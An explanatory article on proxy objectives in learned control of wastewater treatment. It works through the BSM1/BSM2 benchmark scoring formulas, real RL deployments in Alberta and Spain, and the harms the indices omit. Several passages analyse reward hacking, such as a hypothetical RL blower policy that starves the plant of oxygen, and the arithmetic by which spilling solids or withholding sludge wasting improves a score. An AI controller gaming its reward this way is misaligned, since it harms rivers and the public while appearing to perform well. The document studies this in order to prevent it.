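# Proxy objectives in learned control of critical infrastructure and the harms their cost functions omit

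## How infrastructure is controlled and why controllers are given a score

Automatic controllers run water works, sewage treatment plants, power grids and pumping networks. A controller is a device or program that uses measurements, such as a water level or an oxygen concentration, to set valves, pumps, blowers or switches. Traditionally, engineers write the rule that links measurements to actions. In learned control, an algorithm searches for the rule that gets the best numerical score. The score usually adds up a few measured quantities, such as energy use and pollutant concentrations. People who depend on the infrastructure also care about things the score leaves out, and a controller can improve its score while making those things worse.

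Sewage treatment is a good case for studying this problem because researchers have published standard simulated plants with the full formulas for scoring them, and others have trained controllers on those plants.

### The activated sludge process

Much of the pollution in sewage is organic matter that bacteria can digest. In the activated sludge process, the plant mixes sewage with a dense population of microorganisms and blows air through the mixture. The microorganisms consume the organic matter and grow in clumps called flocs. The mixture then flows into a settling tank (the settler), where the flocs sink and clear water runs off at the top. This water, the effluent, usually goes to a river or the sea. Pumps return part of the settled sludge to the start of the process to keep the population up. Since the bacteria multiply, operators also remove some sludge for treatment and disposal.

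Removing nitrogen takes two further steps, which require opposite conditions. Sewage contains ammonium, which is toxic to aquatic life. One group of bacteria uses oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrate (nitrification). Nitrate still fertilises rivers and lakes, so the plant relies on other bacteria to turn it into harmless nitrogen gas (denitrification). They do this only in water that has digestible carbon and no dissolved oxygen. A plant that removes nitrogen therefore has both aerated and unaerated tanks.

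The International Water Association (IWA) has a standard plant of this kind, Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1 (BSM1), on which researchers can compare controllers under identical conditions. The IWA Task Group's *Benchmarking of Control Strategies for Wastewater Treatment Plants* (2020) describes a layout of two unaerated tanks of 1,000 cubic metres each, three aerated tanks of 1,333 cubic metres each and a settler of 6,000 cubic metres. The plant receives 18,446 cubic metres of sewage on an average dry day. A larger model, BSM2, adds a first settling stage and sludge treatment.

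Operators and controllers influence such a plant through its control handles. The main ones are:

- air supply: more air speeds up nitrification but costs electricity, and surplus oxygen can travel back to the unaerated tanks and hinder denitrification;
- internal recycle: pumps carry water from the last aerated tank back to the first tank, so that nitrate reaches the bacteria that can remove it (in BSM1 the default flow is three times the incoming sewage);
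- sludge return and sludge wasting: these flows determine how much biomass the plant holds and how old it is, and a change in wasting may take weeks to show its full effect;
- chemical doses: added carbon feeds denitrification, iron salts bind phosphorus, and polymers help particles to clump and settle.

BSM1 has about 30 individual handles and BSM2 about 60, although the Task Group concedes that a real plant may not offer so many.

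### Set points and three kinds of controller

A set point is the value at which a controller should hold a measurement. The default strategy for BSM1 has two set points. One control loop holds nitrate in the second unaerated tank at 1 gram of nitrogen per cubic metre by changing the internal recycle. The other holds dissolved oxygen in the last tank at 2 grams per cubic metre by changing the air supply.

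Both loops use proportional-integral (PI) control, which remains the dominant form in treatment plants. The controller calculates the error *e*, the gap between the set point and the measurement, and sets the handle *u* to

$$u(t) = u_0 + K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds\right)$$

The first term in the bracket responds to the present error. The integral adds up past errors, so the controller keeps adjusting until the error is zero. An engineer chooses the starting value *u*₀, the strength *K* and the integral time *T*ᵢ.

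This formula does not include the performance of the plant as a whole, so the engineer needs an objective that does, both to choose the set points and to judge the result. The table illustrates this with average effluent concentrations, in grams of nitrogen per cubic metre, from the IWA Task Group's simulations of BSM2.

| Strategy | Ammonium | Nitrate | Total nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed air supply, no feedback | 1.65 | 7.47 | 11.20 |
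| Oxygen held at 2 g/m³ | 0.47 | 11.05 | 13.53 |
| Oxygen set point adjusted to ammonium, with half the carbon dose | 1.11 | 7.85 | 10.94 |

The plain oxygen loop cut ammonium sharply, yet total nitrogen rose by about a fifth compared with no feedback at all, because the extra oxygen travelled back to the unaerated tanks. The third strategy stacks one PI controller on another. The outer controller aims for 1.5 grams of ammonium nitrogen in the last tank and moves that tank's oxygen set point between 0 and 3 grams to get there. It used less oxygen on average and produced the lowest total nitrogen, but it let through more than twice as much ammonium as the plain oxygen loop. Which of the two is better depends on how much weight one gives to ammonium, nitrate and cost. (The Task Group offers the plain loop as a test case only and does not recommend it as the best strategy.)

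In model predictive control (MPC), that weighting becomes part of the controller. At each step the controller uses a model of the plant to predict the results of possible future actions. It selects the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the first action, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) applies a predictive controller to BSM1, whose behaviour takes 145 differential equations to describe, with the following cost at time step *k*:

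$$c_k = \mathrm{EQ}_k + 0.3\,\mathrm{OCI}_k$$

EQ measures effluent quality. Its standard form, the Effluent Quality Index (EQI), is a weighted sum of the pollutant loads that leave the plant. OCI, the Operational Cost Index, is a weighted sum of energy use, sludge production and added chemicals. Both are composite indices, single numbers that combine several measured quantities. With the factor of 0.3, accepting one extra unit of pollution lowers the total cost whenever it saves more than about 3.3 units of operating cost.

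Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a score to find the control rule itself. The algorithm observes the state of the plant, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. By trial and error it adjusts its policy, the rule (often a neural network) that turns states into actions, so as to collect as much reward as it can over time. Formally, it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

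where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Understanding the potential for reinforcement learning based WRRF control optimization* contrasts this with supervised learning, which needs a good historical record to learn from and can inherit the biases of past operators. RL has no such record of correct answers to follow, and so depends all the more on the reward.

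*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization* (2026) studies dosing at a municipal sewage plant in northern China. The state has 15 variables, including sewage flow, incoming phosphorus and dissolved oxygen. The actions are the doses of an iron salt and a polymer. The reward combines penalties for poor effluent quality and abnormal conditions with a charge for chemicals.

The three methods use an objective at different times. With PI control, people use it before and after the controller runs. An MPC controller calculates it at every step. RL uses it during training, and the finished policy can then run without calculating the reward. By then, any omission from the reward has shaped the policy, and correcting it generally requires further training or an outside limit on the controller's actions.

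### Why the score is a proxy

The true objective of a plant is everything its operation should achieve or avoid, including what nobody measures. Engineers tune or train a controller to improve a numerical score, which has to be built from what sensors and models can supply. This score is called a proxy objective because it stands in for what operators and the public want.

Ease of measurement strongly influences what enters the proxy. The IWA Task Group sorts sensors into classes by speed. An oxygen probe responds in about a minute, and a typical nitrate analyser in ten. Instruments for total components, which analyse samples in batches, take 30 minutes. The standard laboratory test for biodegradable matter takes five days, too long for a controller that adjusts air supply by the minute. Even fast sensors can give inaccurate readings. *From Data to Decision*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists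 drift and fouling among the obstacles to automatic control.

Cost also limits what a score can include. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020) reports that researchers in an early RL pilot on drinking water had to add many sensors that normal plants do not have. A utility that wants to use its existing equipment will have fewer quantities from which to build a score.

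Some effects are measurable but appear only after the scoring period ends. BSM1 scores a controller on seven days of operation, which the Task Group considers too short to judge slow processes such as sludge wasting. It therefore extended the scoring period to 364 days in BSM2. Training on the seven-day score would not penalize a policy for damage that appears in the third week.

The model also limits what the score can include. The simulated plant in the Chinese dosing study predicts six effluent indicators, including phosphorus and suspended solids. The same paper warns that prolonged iron dosing can suppress the bacteria that take up phosphorus, and it recommends strict limits on pH and on iron in the returned sludge. The six indicators include neither pH nor iron in the returned sludge. The charge for chemicals discourages heavy iron dosing, but it reflects the cost of the chemical rather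 than the condition of the bacteria.

An omitted harm is damage that a controller's actions can cause but that its proxy objective does not count. Reward hacking means improving the proxy objective in a way that makes the true objective worse.

Example:

A wastewater plant trains an RL policy to control its blowers. The reward is higher when electricity use is low and the effluent is clean, and each training run covers one simulated week. The policy learns to keep oxygen very low. Electricity use falls, the effluent stays within its limits for the week, and the reward goes up. On the real plant, thread-like (filamentous) bacteria that tolerate low oxygen gradually take over. Some weeks later the sludge no longer settles properly, and solids spill over the edge of the settler into the river.

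The loss of settling is the omitted harm, and the low-oxygen policy is the reward hack. Training produced this policy by maximising the score, so the word "hack" does not imply any intent to cheat. A human engineer who tuned a PI controller against the same one-week score could arrive at a similar setting, but an automated search tries far more settings and has no knowledge of sludge that might cause it to stop.

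### Learned control of water infrastructure by 2026

Most published work on RL in this field remains in simulation. In *Pollution-based integrated real-time control for urban drainage systems*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several RL agents in simulation to coordinate sewers, treatment plants and the waters that receive their effluent. The Chinese dosing team had real plant data but considered trial and error on a full-scale plant unacceptable because it could breach effluent limits. They instead fitted a neural network to 227 records, taken roughly once a day, and trained the policies on this virtual plant. The two best policies settled on low doses and scored about 70 points, against 61 for a conventional proportional dosing rule and 46 for random dosing. These scores all come from the virtual plant, so they cannot establish how the real one would respond to the same doses.

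Advisory systems, in which software makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it, have gone further. The best-documented case is a one-year pilot in the 2010s at a wastewater plant that the water company Aqualia operates in Lleida, Spain. *IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources* describes the method as a constrained Markov decision process, which has the same states, actions and rewards as RL but adds limits that the policy must respect. The pilot reduced electricity consumption by 13.5%. *Unleashing analytics to reduce costs and improve quality in wastewater treatment* also reports reductions of 14% in chemicals for phosphorus removal and 17% in sludge production, and states that the system "offer[s] recommendations". Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* covers similar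 tools at several other sites, where they support operators and do not replace them.

In closed-loop operation, the software itself changes the settings of a real plant. The clearest examples that use reinforcement learning come from Alberta, Canada, where the start-up RL Core Technologies (also written RLCore) supplies the software. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people. The system there continually adjusts the amounts of chemicals and how often the filters are washed, within ranges set by the plant's operators. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* calls the project a pilot and reports savings of 13% in chemicals and 15% in water wasted by filter washing, without new equipment.

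The same company's software is also used at Edmonton's wastewater plant, where Alberta Enterprise (2025), an investor, credits it with reducing odours and chemical costs. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports three active water and wastewater sites. A June 2026 press release from RLCore quotes a senior manager at the utility EPCOR confirming cost savings at the utility's wastewater plant.

These accounts are good evidence that RL now adjusts real treatment plants, but weaker evidence of how well it does so. Most come from the supplier, an investor or a customer, and Amii is a research institute where the company's co-founder has held a chair. The Alberta Municipalities summary does not give the period or baseline for its percentages. The savings are in chemicals and water, which are easy to meter, so they do not show whether anything unmetered got worse.

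Independent research on closed-loop operation is scarce. *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins based aeration control* describes autonomous control of a full-scale nitrogen-removal process by a method that borrows from RL, and notes that few such demonstrations exist. A research survey in *Advanced Graph–Physics Hybrid Framework (AGPHF) for Holistic Integration* (2025) calls real-world closed-loop validation of AI control "severely lacking". Xu, Su and colleagues observe in *Making waves beyond adoption of foundation models* that wastewater plants still rely heavily on human-supervised control.

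The Drayton Valley system gives one example of a working objective. According to RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the software adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump, to reduce chemical costs while maintaining high water quality, within "operator managed guardrails". Chemical cost is simple to calculate, but water quality has to be inferred from the plant's sensor readings. If those readings miss something, the guardrails limit how far the software can move the dose.

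## How the standard treatment-plant indices are calculated

BSM1 comes with a fixed test and two main scores, the EQI for pollution and the OCI for running costs. *Benchmark Simulation Model no. 1 (BSM1)* (Alex, Benedetti and colleagues, 2008) sets out the formulas with full simulation results, so anyone can check the scores by hand. The weights in these formulas determine when a controller gains by accepting more of one pollutant to reduce another, or more pollution to reduce cost.

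### The test procedure

A BSM1 test has three stages:

1. The user simulates the plant with a constant inflow for at least 100 days, until the concentrations stop changing.
2. A further 14 days of dry weather follow, with a varying inflow and noisy sensors.
3. From the state reached at that point, the user runs three separate 14-day simulations: one with dry weather, one with a long period of rain and one with two storms.

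The EQI and OCI cover only the last seven days of each final run. The simulation records its results every 15 minutes, and the calculation holds each value constant until the next. Each controller gets one EQI value and one OCI value for each of the three kinds of weather.

### The Effluent Quality Index

The EQI is the average daily load of five pollutants, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\mathrm{EQI} = \frac{1}{1000\,T}\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T}\left(2\,\mathrm{SS} + \mathrm{COD} + 30\,\mathrm{TKN} + 10\,\mathrm{NO} + 2\,\mathrm{BOD_5}\right)Q_e\,dt$$

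*T* is the seven-day scoring period and *Q*ₑ is the effluent flow in cubic metres a day. Concentrations are in grams per cubic metre, and the factor of 1,000 converts grams to kilograms. The result is in kilograms of pollution units a day.

The five quantities are:

- suspended solids (SS), the particles in the water;
- chemical oxygen demand (COD), the oxygen it would take to oxidise the organic matter chemically;
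- Kjeldahl nitrogen (TKN), which is ammonium plus the nitrogen in organic matter;
- nitrate (NO), which here includes nitrite;
- biochemical oxygen demand (BOD₅), the oxygen that microorganisms use in five days to break down organic matter.

These quantities overlap, so a floc of bacteria that escapes from the settler adds to suspended solids, COD, Kjeldahl nitrogen and BOD₅ at once. None of them includes nitrogen that leaves the plant as a gas, whether it is harmless nitrogen gas or the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide.

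Example:

Alex and colleagues publish the plant's steady state in open loop, with constant inflow and fixed settings. The IWA Task Group gives the matching totals for COD, Kjeldahl nitrogen and BOD₅. The effluent flow is 18,061 cubic metres a day.

| Quantity | Concentration (g/m³) | Weight | Pollution units per day | Share of EQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended solids | 12.50 | 2 | 451 | 8.6% |
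| COD | 47.55 | 1 | 859 | 16.3% |
| Kjeldahl nitrogen | 3.63 | 30 | 1,967 | 37.4% |
| Nitrate | 10.42 | 10 | 1,881 | 35.8% |
| BOD₅ | 2.65 | 2 | 96 | 1.8% |
| Total | | | 5,254 | |

Nitrogen accounts for 73% of the index and a larger share of what a controller can influence. Of the 47.55 grams of COD, 30 are dissolved matter that no process in the model breaks down, so they add 542 units a day under any control strategy. Without this matter, nitrogen makes up about 82% of the total.

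A steady state makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the official scores come from the varying inflow. In the dry week, the same fixed settings give an EQI of 6,690. Average ammonium in the effluent rises from 1.7 to 4.8 grams of nitrogen per cubic metre, because the nitrifying bacteria cannot keep up with the peaks in the inflow.

The standard formula also contained a mistake for nearly 20 years. According to the Task Group, the calculation of BOD₅ used a constant of 0.08 instead of 0.20. The correction lowers the EQI in the example by about 11 units, or 0.2%, which is too little to affect most comparisons.

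### Where the weights came from

The weights go back to a tax. Vanrolleghem, Jeppsson and colleagues (1996), in *Integration of Wastewater Treatment Plant Design and Operation*, proposed judging a plant by a single index that puts the effluent, the sludge and the cost of treatment on one scale, such as money. To show how one might price an effluent, they cited the levy that Flanders charged on discharges. It multiplied a unit fine of about 25 ECU a year (the ECU preceded the euro) by a sum of terms for organic matter, metals, nutrients and heat. For a plant that discharges all year, the terms for organic matter and nutrients come to

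$$N_{\text{organic}} = \frac{Q_{\text{day}}}{180}\left(0.35\,\frac{\mathrm{SS}}{500} + 0.45\,\frac{2\,\mathrm{BOD_5}+\mathrm{COD}}{1350}\right), \qquad N_{\text{nutrients}} = \frac{Q_{\text{year}}\,(\mathrm{N}+\mathrm{P})}{10\,000}$$

with the daily flow in litres and the yearly flow in cubic metres.

The EQI weights follow from these fractions. A gram of suspended solids costs 2.1 times as much as a gram of COD, and a gram of BOD₅ exactly twice as much, so the weights are 2 for suspended solids, 1 for COD and 2 for BOD₅. A gram of nitrogen costs about 20 times as much as a gram of COD if the discharge permit gives both terms the same factor. Benedetti, Bixio and Vanrolleghem confirm this origin in *Benchmarking of WWTP design by assessing costs, effluent quality and process variability* and add phosphorus to their version of the index. The standard EQI has no term for phosphorus, metals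 or heat, although the levy charged for all three.

The levy also did not distinguish between ammonium and nitrate. The Task Group changed the two nitrogen weights to their present values of 30 and 10 "to promote ammonia removal". The older index appears to have used 20 for both. *Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1* (Saagi, 2014) scored one simulated plant under the original and updated rules, and a common weight of 20 reproduces the plant's original EQI to within 0.1%.

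This change can reverse the ranking of two control strategies. For the dry week, the table compares the plant in open loop with the plant under BSM1's default controllers, the two PI loops for nitrate and oxygen. The last row is recalculated from the pollutant loads that Alex and colleagues report.

| | Open loop | Default controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium (g N/m³) | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Nitrate (g N/m³) | 8.8 | 12.4 |
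| Total nitrogen (g N/m³) | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| EQI with weights of 30 and 10 | 6,690 | 6,123 |
| EQI with weights of 20 and 20 | 7,066 | 7,552 |

The default controllers improve the effluent quality index by 8% under the present weights but worsen it by 7% under equal weights, although the effluent is the same in both cases.

Under Danish charges from 1994, the plant would owe almost the same amount with either strategy. Vanrolleghem and colleagues give rates of 4 ECU per kilogram of ammonium nitrogen and 2.5 ECU per kilogram of nitrate nitrogen. Before any surcharge for exceeding a limit, the plant would owe about 742 ECU a day in open loop and 744 ECU with the default controllers. The toxicity of ammonium is a good reason to weight it more heavily, but how much more depends on the river or sea that receives the effluent, and neither index includes any information about those waters.

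### The Operational Cost Index

The BSM1 formula for operating cost is

$$\mathrm{OCI} = \mathrm{AE} + \mathrm{PE} + 5\,\mathrm{SP} + 3\,\mathrm{EC} + \mathrm{ME}$$

AE, PE and ME are the energy used for aeration, pumping and mixing, in kilowatt-hours a day. SP is the sludge for disposal, in kilograms of solids a day. EC is the external carbon that operators add, in kilograms of COD a day. Since a kilowatt-hour has a weight of 1, one cost unit is in effect the price of a kilowatt-hour, and disposing of a kilogram of sludge costs five units.

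Example:

For the same open-loop steady state, the terms are as follows.

- Aeration: the energy is 8/1,800 times the sum, over the tanks, of volume multiplied by the oxygen transfer coefficient (a measure of how fast the aerators dissolve oxygen). The formula assumes that a kilowatt-hour dissolves 1.8 kilograms of oxygen. The three aerated tanks of 1,333 cubic metres have coefficients of 240, 240 and 84 per day, which gives 3,341.4.
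- Pumping: the internal recycle costs 0.004 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, the sludge return 0.008 and the waste sludge 0.05. With flows of 55,338, 18,446 and 385 cubic metres a day, this gives 388.2.
- Sludge: 385 cubic metres a day at 6.394 kilograms per cubic metre make 2,462 kilograms. Multiplied by 5, this gives 12,308.4.
- External carbon: the plant receives none in this case.
- Mixing: the two unaerated tanks need 0.005 kilowatts per cubic metre to keep the sludge from settling, which gives 240.

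The total is 16,278. Sludge makes up 76% of it and aeration 21%. Cutting aeration energy by a tenth would lower the index by 334, or 2%. A controller could achieve the same reduction by producing 67 kilograms less sludge a day, a decrease of less than 3%.

The large share of sludge is partly due to later revisions. The Task Group replaced the first formula for aeration energy because aeration tended to dominate the other costs. It also replaced a common pumping rate of 0.04 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre with the separate rates above, which cut the calculated pumping energy for the internal recycle to a tenth. On Saagi's plant, these two revisions lowered the OCI from 22,603 to 15,742, and the new nitrogen weights lowered the EQI from 7,047 to 4,673. These figures are not comparable with the worked examples because Saagi used a different biological model. A published index value is therefore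 hard to interpret unless the paper states which version of the rules it follows.

Scoring programs can also contain errors. When Saagi compared two implementations of the same plant, most of the mistakes were in the scripts that calculate the scores or set the starting values. One script counted suspended solids twice in both COD and BOD₅, and another line read the wrong variable for effluent nitrate. An algorithm that trains on such a script will optimise the faulty score.

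The weight of 5 for sludge also depends on location. Benedetti and colleagues assumed disposal costs typical of western Europe, where operators are not allowed to spread the sludge on land and landfill is heavily taxed. They note that disposal can cost as little as a tenth as much where farms can take the sludge. With a weight of 0.5, the OCI in the example would be about 5,200 and sludge would account for only 24% of it, so energy would become the main cost to reduce.

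### The price of a kilogram of solids

The sludge term in the OCI covers the solids that operators remove for disposal, but not the solids that leave with the effluent over the weir at the edge of the settler.

If the plant wastes the kilogram, the OCI rises by 5. (Pumping adds less than 0.01.) If the kilogram goes over the weir, the OCI does not rise at all, but the EQI does. With the composition of the solids in the worked example, the increase is:

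| Contribution of 1 kg of solids | Amount (kg) | Weight | Pollution units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended solids | 1.000 | 2 | 2.00 |
| COD | 1.333 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Kjeldahl nitrogen | 0.097 | 30 | 2.90 |
| BOD₅ | 0.194 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Total | | | 6.62 |

To compare 5 cost units with 6.62 pollution units, a designer needs an exchange rate. Let λ be the price of one pollution unit in cost units. Spilling the kilogram is cheaper than wasting it if

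$$6.62\,\lambda < 5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda < 0.755$$

Most published exchange rates are on the safe side of this threshold. The predictive controller described in the previous section weights a pollution unit at about 3.3 cost units. At that rate, a spilled kilogram adds 22 units to the controller's objective and a wasted one adds 5. Adding the two indices unweighted (λ = 1) still favours wasting, but only by 6.62 to 5.

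Under the Flemish levy formula, a kilogram of COD, which is one pollution unit, cost about 0.13 ECU. At that rate, spilling would be cheaper only if electricity cost more than about 0.17 ECU per kilowatt-hour. The Danish charges imply 0.13 ECU per pollution unit for ammonium and 0.25 for nitrate, so they would raise this electricity price threshold or leave it much the same. These prices are from the 1990s, and a designer would need current local ones.

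Designers may also scale the indices before adding them, which can hide the exchange rate. For example, a reward might divide the EQI and the OCI by their steady-state values of 5,254 and 16,278 and then take a weighted average. With equal weights, λ is 3.1. If effluent quality receives less than about 20% of the weight, λ falls below 0.755 and spilling scores better. A designer who chose such weights to emphasise energy savings might not notice that they also favour spilling.

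The published BSM1 results already contain a case in which lost solids make a plant look cheaper. Alex and colleagues ran the open-loop plant with the same fixed settings in all three kinds of weather:

| Weather | EQI | OCI | Sludge for disposal (kg/day) | Solids over the weir (kg/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6,690 | 16,148 | 2,436 | 235 |
| Rain | 8,951 | 15,735 | 2,353 | 385 |
| Storm | 8,198 | 17,007 | 2,607 | 313 |

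Energy use is identical in all three runs. The plant produced more sludge in total in the rainy week than in the dry week, yet its OCI was 413 units lower because the extra flow carried another 150 kilograms of solids a day into the effluent. Alex and colleagues also calculate total sludge production, which includes these losses, but the OCI does not use it. If it did, the OCI would be 17,658 for the rainy week and 17,321 for the dry week. A kilogram of solids lost to the effluent would then add as much to the OCI as a kilogram removed as waste sludge, and would also incur the pollution charge, so no positive exchange rate could make losing solids to the effluent score better than removing them as sludge.

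### Sludge that stays in the tanks

A plant can also avoid disposal for a time by letting sludge build up. The BSM1 formula allows for this:

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{T}\left[M(t_0+T) - M(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} W(t)\,dt\right]$$

*M* is the mass of solids in the reactors and the settler, and *W* is the rate at which the plant wastes solids. Keeping a kilogram of solids in the tanks raises *M* by as much as it lowers the amount wasted, so the index doesn't change. The Task Group says it chose this detailed calculation to prevent users from temporarily "storing" sludge during the scoring period.

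Example:

Suppose a controller keeps the waste sludge valve closed for the whole scoring week. If sludge production continues at 2,462 kilograms a day and losses over the weir do not change, about 17 tonnes of sludge are added to the 25 tonnes already in the plant. With the BSM1 formula, SP stays at 2,462 and the OCI barely changes. If the reward penalizes only the sludge removed, SP drops to zero and the OCI falls from 16,278 to about 3,950. The controller then appears to have cut operating costs by three quarters, but the plant still has to dispose of the sludge the following week.

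The example holds sludge production constant. In practice, older sludge decays a little more, which reduces the total, and a fuller settler loses more solids over the weir. The formula stops counting those solids once they pass the weir, so counting stored sludge removes the gain from delay but not the gain from spilling.

The two ways of counting are easy to confuse, even in official results. For the dry week, the Task Group's table lists 2,462 kilograms of sludge a day and an OCI of 16,152. But five times 2,462 plus the energy terms is 16,279. The published OCI fits a sludge figure of about 2,436 kilograms, the figure Alex and colleagues report. The table probably shows the sludge removed, while the OCI also reflects a small fall in the amount stored.

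On a real plant, there is a practical reason to penalize only the sludge removed, which can be calculated from a flow meter and a solids probe on the waste line. The stored mass is harder to measure. The recommended noise assumption in BSM1 for a probe in the reactors is 250 grams per cubic metre. Across 6,000 cubic metres, that amounts to 1.5 tonnes, more than half a day's sludge production. Averaging over time reduces the error, but a reward calculated every few minutes leaves little time for it.

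BSM1 has a further safeguard outside the formula. Alex and colleagues advise that, in principle, users should not manipulate the waste flow in this short test. The sludge is about nine days old on average, longer than the scoring period. However, the same document lists the waste flow among the control handles, with a range from 0 to 1,844.6 cubic metres a day. Someone who builds a training environment from that list can easily miss the advice. A later section describes an RL agent that stopped wasting sludge.

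### What BSM2 changed

BSM2 keeps the EQI weights but also counts as effluent the sewage that bypassed the whole plant and the sewage that received only the first settling stage. A controller therefore cannot improve the index by sending sewage around the treatment tanks.

The cost index has new terms, because the larger plant digests its sludge and burns the resulting methane in a gas engine:

$$\mathrm{OCI} = \mathrm{AE} + \mathrm{PE} + 3\,\mathrm{SP} + 3\,\mathrm{EC} + \mathrm{ME} - 6\,\mathrm{MP} + \max(0,\ \mathrm{HE} - 7\,\mathrm{MP})$$

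MP is methane production in kilograms a day, and HE is the energy needed to heat the digester. Each kilogram of methane receives a credit of 6 for electricity and supplies 7 kilowatt-hours of heat. Heat beyond what the digester needs receives no credit.

The Task Group's open-loop results can be used to check the calculation. Aeration adds 4,000 units, pumping 441, sludge 7,962 (for 2,654 kilograms), external carbon 2,400 (for 800 kilograms) and mixing 768. Methane production of 1,059 kilograms subtracts 6,354. The engine supplies 7,413 kilowatt-hours of heat, more than the 4,177 the digester needs, so the last term is zero. The total is 9,217, close to the published value of 9,221, which is an average from four simulation programs.

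The weight for sludge fell from 5 to 3 because the plant now does part of the processing itself. For solids with the same composition as in BSM1, this lowers the threshold for profitable spilling from 0.755 to about 0.45. The methane credit lowers it further because spilled solids never reach the digester.

BSM2 also separates training from scoring. After a start-up period with constant inflow, the simulation covers 609 days of varying inflow. The first 63 days let the plant settle into a realistic state, the next 182 are for tuning or training the controller, and the final 364 are scored. The Task Group specifies that users simulate the final period only after they have finished tuning. Otherwise, a learned controller could fit the rainfall and temperatures of the test year. This separation does not correct for anything the formula omits, because the same formula applies in both periods.

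### Why effluent limits are reported separately

Both models use the same five effluent limits, in grams per cubic metre:

- total nitrogen: 18;
- COD: 100;
- ammonium nitrogen: 4;
- suspended solids: 30;
- BOD₅: 10.

The effluent limits do not appear in the EQI or the OCI. Users report breaches alongside the indices, as the number of times a concentration rises above its limit and the percentage of time it spends there. Two 15-minute breaches take up the same total time as one 30-minute breach but count as two violations instead of one. Users also report the levels that ammonium, total nitrogen and suspended solids exceed 5% of the time.

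The Task Group chose the limits arbitrarily, and they match no known permit. It compares them with values at 15-minute intervals, whereas real regulations may use daily, monthly or yearly averages. The group also wanted criteria that do not depend on location and that users can adapt, and building one set of limits into the index would have worked against this because permits differ from place to place.

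A second reason is that the EQI is proportional to the pollutant load, so a gram of ammonium adds the same amount whether the concentration is 1 gram per cubic metre or 10. The EQI kept only the steady rise from a charge that Vanrolleghem and colleagues had suggested. Their charge also jumps at the discharge limit, rises more steeply above it, and becomes very high at the permit limit, since a breach there may close the facility.

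The EQI can therefore improve while breaches increase. In the dry week, the default controllers lowered the EQI by 8% and cut the share of time above the ammonium limit from 62.5% to 17.1%, but the share of time above the total nitrogen limit rose from 8.2% to 18.3%.

Adding a penalty for exceeding the limits to the reward would deal with breaches but still permit damage below them. In the steady-state example, the effluent contains 12.5 grams of suspended solids per cubic metre. Raising this to the limit of 30 would send another 316 kilograms of sludge into the river every day. By the same arithmetic, the effluent would still meet all five limits, while the EQI would rise by 2,094 units and the OCI would fall by 1,581. If each pollution unit is counted as 0.5 cost units, the combined score would improve by 534 units a day.

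## What the indices leave out

The EQI and OCI count pollutants and running costs, but a treatment plant also affects the climate, public health, its own machinery and the river downstream. A designer who wants a controller to account for these effects first has to know why the indices omit them. Adding a sensor helps little unless the reward also includes a term that uses its readings, and any such term needs a sensor or a model to supply its value.

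### Seven causes of omission

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The simulator does not calculate the harm | The standard BSM1 and BSM2 produce no nitrous oxide |
| The simulator calculates it, but the plant has no sensor for it | The mass of nitrifying bacteria in the tanks |
| Instruments record it, but the score gives it no price | The number of times a blower starts and stops |
| The price is too low | Extra nitrate after the plant stops adding carbon |
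| An average hides it | A two-hour peak of ammonium |
| It appears after the scoring period | Sludge that stops settling some weeks later |
| It occurs outside the plant | Greenhouse gases from sludge after disposal |

The mass of nitrifying bacteria matters most in winter, when they grow slowly. *Balancing effluent quality, economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions* (Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues, 2014) simulates a plant that wastes 450 cubic metres of sludge a day in summer but only 300 in winter, to keep enough of these bacteria. A controller that kept wasting sludge at the summer rate would gradually lose them, and its ammonium probe would show nothing unusual until too few were left to treat the sewage.

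A score can include a pollutant and still give it too little weight, as the carbon dose shows. In *Minimising Overall Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Wastewater Treatment Plants*, Corominas, Flores-Alsina and colleagues ran a modified BSM2 with and without external carbon. Without the dose, the OCI was 6,769 cost units lower, falling from 13,254 to 6,485, and the EQI was 2,230 pollution units higher, rising from 6,181 to 8,411. Stopping the dose therefore improves any combined score that weights a pollution unit at less than about 3.0 cost units. If nitrate accounts for the whole rise in the EQI, total nitrogen in the effluent goes from 13 to about 24 grams per cubic metre, above the benchmark limit of 18.

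Averaging hides harm that depends on concentration.

Example:

Two plants discharge the same constant flow. The first has 2 grams of ammonium nitrogen per cubic metre in its effluent all day. The second has 0.5 grams for 22 hours and 18.5 grams for the other two. Both average 2 grams, so ammonium adds the same amount to both EQI values. But for two hours a day, fish below the second plant are exposed to effluent at more than four times the benchmark limit for ammonium.

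Such peaks often come from the liquid left after a plant digests and dewaters its sludge. This liquid is rich in ammonium, and BSM2 returns it to the treatment tanks as it is produced, even when they are already heavily loaded. Flores-Alsina and colleagues tested using a timer to store the liquid during the day and return it at night. This smoothed the ammonium peaks, but the EQI improved only slightly and the extra pumping raised the OCI a little. Training a controller on the two indices would therefore provide little reward for this strategy.

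The OCI adds the same cost for each kilogram of sludge that leaves the plant, whatever harm it causes afterward. Flores-Alsina and colleagues cite estimates that nitrous oxide and methane from sludge disposal could make up as much as 40% of a plant's total emissions. Even their extended model leaves out these gases, along with the nitrous oxide that can form in the river from ammonium in the effluent.

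An index can leave out a harm for several of these reasons at once. A designer who adds nitrous oxide to the simulator still has to choose its weight in the cost function, and the real plant still needs an instrument to measure the gas or a reliable way to estimate it.

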